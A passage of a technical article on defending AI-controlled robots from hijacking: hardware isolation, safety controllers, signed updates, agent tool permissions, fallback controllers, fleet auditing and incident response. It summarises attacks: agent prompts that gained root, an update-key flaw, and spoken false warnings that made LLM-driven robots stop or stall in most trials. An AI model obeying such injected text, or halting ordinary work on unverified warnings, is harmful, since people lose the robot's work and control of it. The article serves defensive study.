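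Moving large amounts of data into the protected program was 0–3% slower than with an ordinary program. Single requests to Linux took 1.2 to 3.5 times as long on average, but this added less than 40 microseconds to each. The prototype's Raspberry Pi lacks some of the memory protection that TrustZone needs, so the researchers used a technique from hypervisors instead. Their design doesn't protect against attackers who can open the drone. A hijacked Linux can also withhold or alter network data, so the planner needs encryption and must be able to fly the drone safely without new instructions.

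An alternative is to protect only a check on the controller's output. In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) leave the controller on the non-secure side. The secure side holds the controller's inputs and settings, tests whether its output makes physical sense, and responds if the test fails. They argue that moving the whole controller across would make the secure side larger and harder to verify, and that each controller update would then give attackers a way in. When they tried the design on a car's anti-lock brakes, the check added very little computing and detected large changes to the output sooner than small ones. The check relies on sensor readings from the vehicle's network, so false readings could make its results wrong.

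Protected areas can themselves cause timing problems. On small controllers, some secure programs must run without interruption, which makes the ordinary side miss ticks of its clock. For example, if the clock ticks every millisecond and a secure program runs for 5 milliseconds, the ordinary side may count one tick instead of five. If this happens ten times a second, its clock loses 40 milliseconds every second, and a motor controller that relies on it will calculate speed incorrectly.

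*Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) confirmed the effect in two common real-time operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr, and examined how it affects electric motor control. In the proposed fix, the secure side keeps the correct time and adds the missing ticks when its program finishes. This requires no new hardware or operating system changes. The objection about real-time control is therefore partly right, because careless isolation can disturb a motor, but engineers can correct this particular error.

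### A physically separate safety controller

The strongest barrier is a safety controller on its own chip, with its own memory and software. It sits between the main computer and the motors and enforces limits whatever the AI commands. The delivery robot's safety controller might cut power to the wheels if the speed exceeds 1.5 metres a second, if a bumper touches something, or if the main computer sends nothing for 0.2 seconds. At 1 metre a second, the robot would travel 20 centimetres during those 0.2 seconds, plus its braking distance.

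If the main computer can't rewrite the controller's software, an attacker can't change these limits, even with root on the main computer or by exploiting a flaw in Linux or a hypervisor. Feng and colleagues call the layer of sensors and motors the last line of defence against physical harm, and argue for hardware safeguards as well as software ones.

Separate hardware doesn't protect the motors if it accepts every command. The drone in *Ringmaster* had a separate autopilot, but Habeeb and colleagues found that any program on the companion computer could take control of the drone or make it crash. The autopilot accepted a command to switch off the motors in mid-air. A safety controller needs a short list of commands it will accept and rules for when each one is safe. Cutting power suits a wheeled robot, but it would make a drone or a walking humanoid fall.

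The controller also can't recognise a harmful task that stays within its limits, such as delivering a parcel to the wrong person. Its timing is steady because no other program competes for its processor, so the added burden is mainly hardware. Yen and colleagues put the safety cell on the main chip because, they note, extra boards add expense, wiring and possible points of failure. Sharing the main chip seems a reasonable compromise for a light arm in a workshop, but a separate chip is easier to justify for a heavy humanoid near children.

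### Secure boot, signed updates and rollback protection

All the software barriers depend on the robot starting with the right software. An attacker who can replace Linux can also remove its access rules, and may be able to start a hypervisor with the wrong settings.

Secure boot checks the software each time the robot starts. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to Linux. Signed updates work like signed commands. The manufacturer keeps the private key, and the robot needs only the public one.

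*CVE-2026-1442* (AHA!, 2026) describes a different design for Unitree's updates, in which the same key material locks and unlocks an update and every robot has to contain that material to install one. According to AHA!, someone who extracts it and alters an update could overwrite the whole operating system, disable the robot permanently or install a backdoor that survives later updates. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, found the flaw.

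According to NVD, there was no publicly documented way to get an altered update onto a robot without the owner's knowledge. AHA! rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10, assuming that an attacker needs local access and some action by a user. It lists a proof of concept but doesn't report any attacks that used the flaw. The flaw would be much more dangerous if an attacker could combine it with another in how robots download their updates.

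AHA! suggests that Unitree verify updates with signatures. It did not try to notify the company before publishing, citing Unitree's past hostility to such reports. This is hard to defend, since Unitree had opened an official reporting programme three months earlier. Signatures would also stop hobbyists from using the same flaw to change the software on robots they own. A manufacturer could let owners add their own key, if doing so required physical access and erased the robot's stored credentials.

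An attacker could reinstall an old version of the software that has a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in memory where the number can only go up. For example, if version 6 had a Bluetooth flaw, the manufacturer could set the minimum to 7, and a robot running version 8 would refuse to install version 6. The manufacturer has to raise the minimum carefully, because a robot can't return to a version below it if the newer one turns out to be faulty.

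Longari and colleagues point out that secure boot and signed updates don't stop an attacker who exploits a memory error while the software is running. The buffer overflow in the G1's Wi-Fi set-up program is one such error. Restarting the robot would remove an attacker who had changed nothing in storage, but the flaw would remain.

### Limiting what an AI agent can do

A language-model agent's permissions need to be restricted like any other program's. Researchers gained root on a Unitree humanoid with a single sentence because its agent had tools that could run code as root. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), agents typically have access to every tool, even those the task doesn't require. In an example from *AC4A* (2026), a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar has to let it read and change the whole calendar.

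The robot's software should accept only a tool's name and a few values from the model, and check each one, to keep the model's text from becoming a system command. Suppose the delivery robot's model can call a tool named "go to", with a place and a speed. The software checks that the tool is on its list, that the place is on the map and that the speed is at most 1 metre a second. It then calls a fixed function with those values. If the model puts a system command where the place should be, the software rejects the call because the map has no such place.

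This protection disappears if the software pastes the model's text into a command line, as Unitree's software did with Wi-Fi passwords, or if a tool runs any code the model writes. The tools should therefore run under an account with few permissions, so that a mistake in one of them doesn't give the attacker root access.

*ROSClaw* (2026) applies such checks to robots that use ROS 2. Before each tool call, the software compares the request with a list of permitted topics, services and actions, and enforces a speed limit. Without the list, the agent could get around a speed limit on one topic by sending movement commands through another. The agent may be able to see functions that it isn't permitted to use. The software logs blocked calls, and a separate emergency stop works whatever the agent does.

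Permissions can also expire. *SafeHarness* (2026) sorts an agent's tools into five levels of risk, from reading data to destructive actions. At the start of a session, the agent receives a signed pass for each tool it may use, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. The delivery robot's agent might get passes for 20 movements in the next half hour and none for changing settings. If the system detects an attack, it withdraws the most dangerous tools first. *AC4A* limits permissions by object, which on a robot could mean access to one floor of a building's map rather than the whole map. *AC4A* tested its method on web services, so it would still need testing on robots.

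These checks have to run on the robot, where someone who hijacks the cloud model can't switch them off. They still let through everything on the permitted list, so an attacker could combine 20 allowed movements to block a fire exit.

Someone also has to write the list of permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that an agent often has no developer to set its permissions, only a user who describes a task in plain language and may know nothing about security. A robot maker is better placed to write the list because it knows which motors, rooms and speeds a delivery involves. It could ship the robot with a short list and make the owner approve each addition.

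## What should a robot do when a takeover is suspected?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot has to reach a safe state before anyone can deal with the attacker. A safe state is one it can stay in without hurting people. For many machines that means standing still with the power off, but a robot that balances, flies or carries a load may be more dangerous without power.

### Why stopping is not always safe

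Conventional machine safety relies on cutting the power. This stops factory arms and wheeled vehicles safely but makes a walking humanoid fall, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. A humanoid's safe state is standing upright, which requires power and working balance software.

| Robot | Effect of cutting the power | Safer response |
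|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | It brakes or rolls to a stop | Brake, then cut the power, unless it is on a slope or in the middle of a road |
| Walking humanoid | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Finish the step and stand with both feet on the ground |
| Drone | It drops out of the air | Hover briefly, then land somewhere clear |
| Arm holding a load | Brakes may hold the joints, but some grippers let go | Lower the load slowly, then cut the power |

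Ding and colleagues built a small work area around a Unitree G1, with a light barrier across the open side. If someone crosses the barrier, a safety-rated controller sends a wireless stop command and the robot halts on its feet. It also stands still if the connection fails, and a person must approve the restart. The parts that detect the person and trigger the stop can meet existing safety standards, but the part that brings the humanoid to a standstill can't yet, because it depends on uncertified balance software.

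That is a bigger problem in a takeover than in an ordinary fault. Laflamme's attacks on the G1 reached the computer that controls the robot's walking, so an attacker could also disable the safe stop.

A humanoid also can't stop safely from every position. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a fixed stopping routine would succeed from the robot's current position and movement. Success means reaching a stable stance without falling, hitting anything or overextending a joint. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the monitor starts the routine while it is still likely to work. The researchers trained the monitor in simulation for a known task and setting, then used it on a real G1. A hijacker could order movements outside that task or setting, where the monitor's estimates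 may be wrong.

If the robot cannot avoid falling, it can at least fall in a controlled way. *Physical AI* recommends separate, tested controllers for falling and for getting up.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex design gives a robot two controllers. A complex one, such as a VLA, does the work, and a simple, trusted one takes over if the complex one is about to cause trouble. A third program, the decision module, chooses between them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

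The decision module has to act while the trusted controller can still recover the robot. For example, a robot driving towards a staircase at 1.5 metres a second, with a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, needs 0.56 metres to stop. The trusted controller can stop it if braking starts 1 metre from the stairs, but not if braking starts at 0.4 metres, even though the robot has not yet fallen.

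Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the trusted controller can keep the robot safe. For each command the complex controller proposes, the decision module predicts the state *x′* that the robot would reach after a short time *T*. The switching condition is:

If *x′* is in *R*, carry out the command. Otherwise, switch to the trusted controller.

If the robot starts in *R* and the predictions are right, every accepted command leaves it in *R*. So when the module rejects a command, the robot is still in a state the trusted controller can handle.

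The decision module also needs time to act. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for safe robots, switches controllers when the robot could leave the safe region in less than two checking periods, or 0.2 seconds with a check every 0.1 seconds. A robot with slightly more than 0.2 seconds left at one check will still have more than 0.1 seconds left at the next.

The trusted controller doesn't have to stop the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system whose backup is a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

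In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres a second. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers repeatedly reversed the complex controller's steering. In 4,000 idealised simulations, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was enough. With the same setting, the real robot strayed 5.4 to 11.4 metres from its path, depending on the test. Predicting 0.5 seconds ahead still failed in a few cases, while 0.75 seconds kept every deviation below 0.7 metres.

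The mathematical guarantee therefore depended on the accuracy of the model of the robot's motion, which left out effects such as wheel slip. The checks took 0.03 milliseconds on average. In three further runs on a city route, Simplex also kept a learned controller within 0.42 metres of the path. However, the researchers injected faults, and an attacker who knew the switching rule might do more harm than a fault.

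Sha's version accepts a command unless it might make the system unstable, so a hijacked server could still send medicine to the wrong ward. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the original design covers faults only in the complex controller, and that safety depends on the other two parts running correctly. To protect against an attacker with root access, both of those parts should run on separate hardware.

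After a suspected takeover, the trusted controller should keep control until a person has dealt with the cause. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the trusted controller stabilises the robot for a minimum time before returning control, while Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot is close to its path again. Both rules make sense after a brief fault, but a hijacker can wait for control to be returned and try again.

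### How far the robot travels before it stops

The distance a robot covers before stopping has two parts, the distance it travels before the monitor reacts and the distance it needs to brake:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the detection time and *a* the braking rate. If the robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second, detection takes one second and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 1.5 + 0.56 metres, or about 2.1 metres, before it stops. The table varies the speed and the detection time.

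| Speed (m/s) | Detection time (s) | Before braking (m) | While braking (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 2.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Halving the speed helps more than halving the detection time, because it shortens both the distance travelled before braking and the braking distance. At full speed, the robot would need 0.56 metres to brake even if detection were instant. To stop within 1 metre in total with a one-second delay before braking, it would have to drive no faster than about 0.83 metres a second.

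These figures assume the attacker can't make the robot speed up during that second or interfere with its brakes, so the safety controller has to enforce the speed limit.

### From the alarm to readmission

Once the alarm sounds, a sensible order of response is:

1. Cut the cloud's authority over movement. The robot should refuse new commands and discard any it has stored. Closing the connection isn't enough, since a LeRobot client may still hold more than a second of actions.
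2. Fall back to a local model or a fixed routine. A delivery robot might pull over to the side of the corridor and wait. A fixed routine in the safety controller is the better choice if the attacker may have altered the local model.
3. Keep evidence. The owner should copy the logs, recent commands and, if possible, the contents of memory to another machine. Restarting first could erase a malicious program that exists only in memory.
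4. Revoke keys. Working from a clean computer, the owner and manufacturer cancel the robot's certificate, its account tokens and any password stored on it. If the attacker seized the cloud server, the manufacturer must also replace the key that signs commands and make every robot reject the old one.
5. Isolate the robot from others. This includes Bluetooth as well as Wi-Fi, because a worm could spread over either.
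6. Restore verified software. The owner reinstalls it from a signed copy, preferably over a cable, and fixes the flaw that let the attacker in.
7. Readmit the robot after checks. It gets new keys and a slow test drive in an empty area, and a person approves its return.

The order of steps can change with the circumstances. If a worm is spreading, the robot should be isolated as soon as it is in a safe state. A drone may need to land before anyone revokes the key its operator uses to command it. If the attacker controlled only the cloud server, the robot's own software may be intact, but the owner should check, because a malicious server may have run code on the robot, as the LeRobot flaw allowed.

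Owners can practise the early steps. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often fallback routines succeed after deliberately injected faults, and how long they take.

A robot can't be trusted to report that it is clean if an attacker may have root access. The malware scanner runs on the computer the attacker controls, so the attacker can alter the scanner, hide files from it or replace its result with "no problems found". Hardware attestation is harder to fake, but it could miss an attacker who broke in after the software loaded. A separate computer should therefore examine the robot's storage. Reinstalling everything is usually safer than finding and undoing each change.

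### Containing one robot in a fleet

Other robots can help with the checking. In *RoboRebound*, Gandhi, Cai and colleagues (2025) present a system that limits how long a compromised robot can misbehave before it loses the use of its motors and radio. They call this bounded-time interaction.

Each robot gets two small trusted chips. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. The chips keep a running digest of everything that passes through them, so the main computer can't secretly edit its log. Without the chips, a compromised robot could move left and falsely log that it was correcting for a strong wind.

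Every few seconds, each robot sends its recent log to several neighbours. A neighbour feeds the recorded inputs into its own copy of the control program and checks whether the outputs match the log. If they do, it returns a token that soon expires. When the motor chip has too few valid tokens, it erases a temporary key and puts the robot into a safe mode. An attacker can't restore the key, because that requires a master key that the owner keeps elsewhere.

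The number of tokens each robot needs depends on how many compromised robots the owner wants to withstand. To withstand three, a robot needs tokens from four others, so that at least one comes from an honest robot.

In the main test, 25 simulated robots travelled to a destination as a group. After 15 seconds, one began sending false positions in other robots' names. Without RoboRebound, the others stayed away from the destination to avoid robots that weren't there. With RoboRebound, the attacker soon lost its tokens and the rest arrived almost as if nothing had happened. RoboRebound didn't shut down any honest robots in any of the experiments, which used up to 324 robots. The chips' code also ran on a real wheeled robot. The chips cost about €3 each, and the more complex one needed only 145 lines of code.

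The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't tamper with the chips, enough honest robots are within radio range, and the number of compromised robots stays below the chosen limit. A worm that exploited the same flaw in every robot could easily push the number past that limit. The control program must also be deterministic (the same inputs must always produce the same outputs), which many AI models aren't guaranteed to be.

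RoboRebound also wouldn't detect most cloud hijacking, because the log would record a hijacked server's order as a genuine input and the neighbours would confirm that the robot had obeyed it.

The time limit may also be too long. Gandhi and colleagues mention warehouse robots that move at 8 metres a second. In their tests, robots requested audits every four seconds, so a robot at that speed could travel 32 metres between audits. Some systems can recover faster. The University of Pennsylvania's *Resilient Execution with Bounded-Time Recovery (REBOUND)* describes an earlier project with the same aim for networks of computers, and Gandhi reports that a simulated car network under attack misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds. But that design can't tell whether a robot's sensor readings are genuine.

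Boston University describes another method, in which robots accuse each other of misbehaviour, check the accusations independently and build a blocklist. The blocklist keeps honest robots from listening to a compromised one, but doesn't stop the compromised robot's motors.

### Attackers can exploit a readiness to stop

The main objection to this approach is that a robot that stops whenever it suspects a takeover is easy to disable. An attacker can do this without controlling the robot, by repeatedly triggering its alarm. Stopping a whole fleet in a hospital or warehouse could do serious harm.

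Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, showed that short safety warnings can stop a simulated home robot. The robot's model received pictures, a task and a transcript of nearby speech, to which they added the warnings. With no defence, the five most effective warnings made the robot stop in 67.6% of trials, averaged over four models. The models were doing what their makers intended, since a robot should stop when someone shouts that it is about to hit them.

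Two different warnings usually worked much better than the same warning twice, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence. An attacker could play the warnings through a hidden speaker, or take over the cloud service that turns speech into text and stop every robot that uses it.

The researchers then tried several defences, each written into the model's instructions. "Any disruption" in the table also includes needless calls for human help and cases where robots kept acknowledging the warning instead of working.

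| Instruction to the model | Full stops, average | Any disruption, range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 45–96% |
| Become cautious instead of stopping | 24.2% | 25–100% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 11–86% |
| Wait for at least three signals in five seconds | 9.1% | 5–87% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 44–100% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 5–98% |

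The highest figures come from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which often stalled even without an attack, so those figures overstate the effect. No instruction worked well on all four models. Telling the models to distrust audio had the worst side effect, because all four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. The rule about registered voices was weak because the model received only text and couldn't recognise a voice.

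Graded responses are still a good idea, but ordinary software should carry them out. On weak evidence, the safety controller could lower the speed limit from 1.5 to 0.5 metres a second, which would cut the stopping distance in the earlier example from 2.06 to 0.56 metres and let the robot keep working. Stronger evidence, such as a command that breaks a physical limit, would trigger the full safe-state routine. An attacker could still slow the robot down, but would gain much less from that than from stopping it.

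To confirm a claim independently, a robot needs a sensor that can test it. A false report of an overheating motor worked better than false reports of a spill or a child, probably because a camera can't see a motor's temperature. A temperature sensor could show whether the motor is overheating, provided the attacker can't alter its readings. Waiting for several spoken warnings is much weaker confirmation, because one attacker can supply them all.

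Human review helps most when deciding whether to restart the robot, because the robot is already safe and there is time to look at the evidence. Review works less well if people have to judge every alarm. Steinberg and Gal warn that frequent false alerts teach operators to ignore them, though they didn't test this with people.

They recommend checking voices before the transcribed text reaches the model, using a separate program to classify warnings, and adding hardware safeguards. They haven't tested these either, and their experiments covered only the model's decisions in simulation. The emergency stop button should bypass any filters a manufacturer adds to spoken or remote warnings, so that a person in danger can stop the robot without the model's approval.
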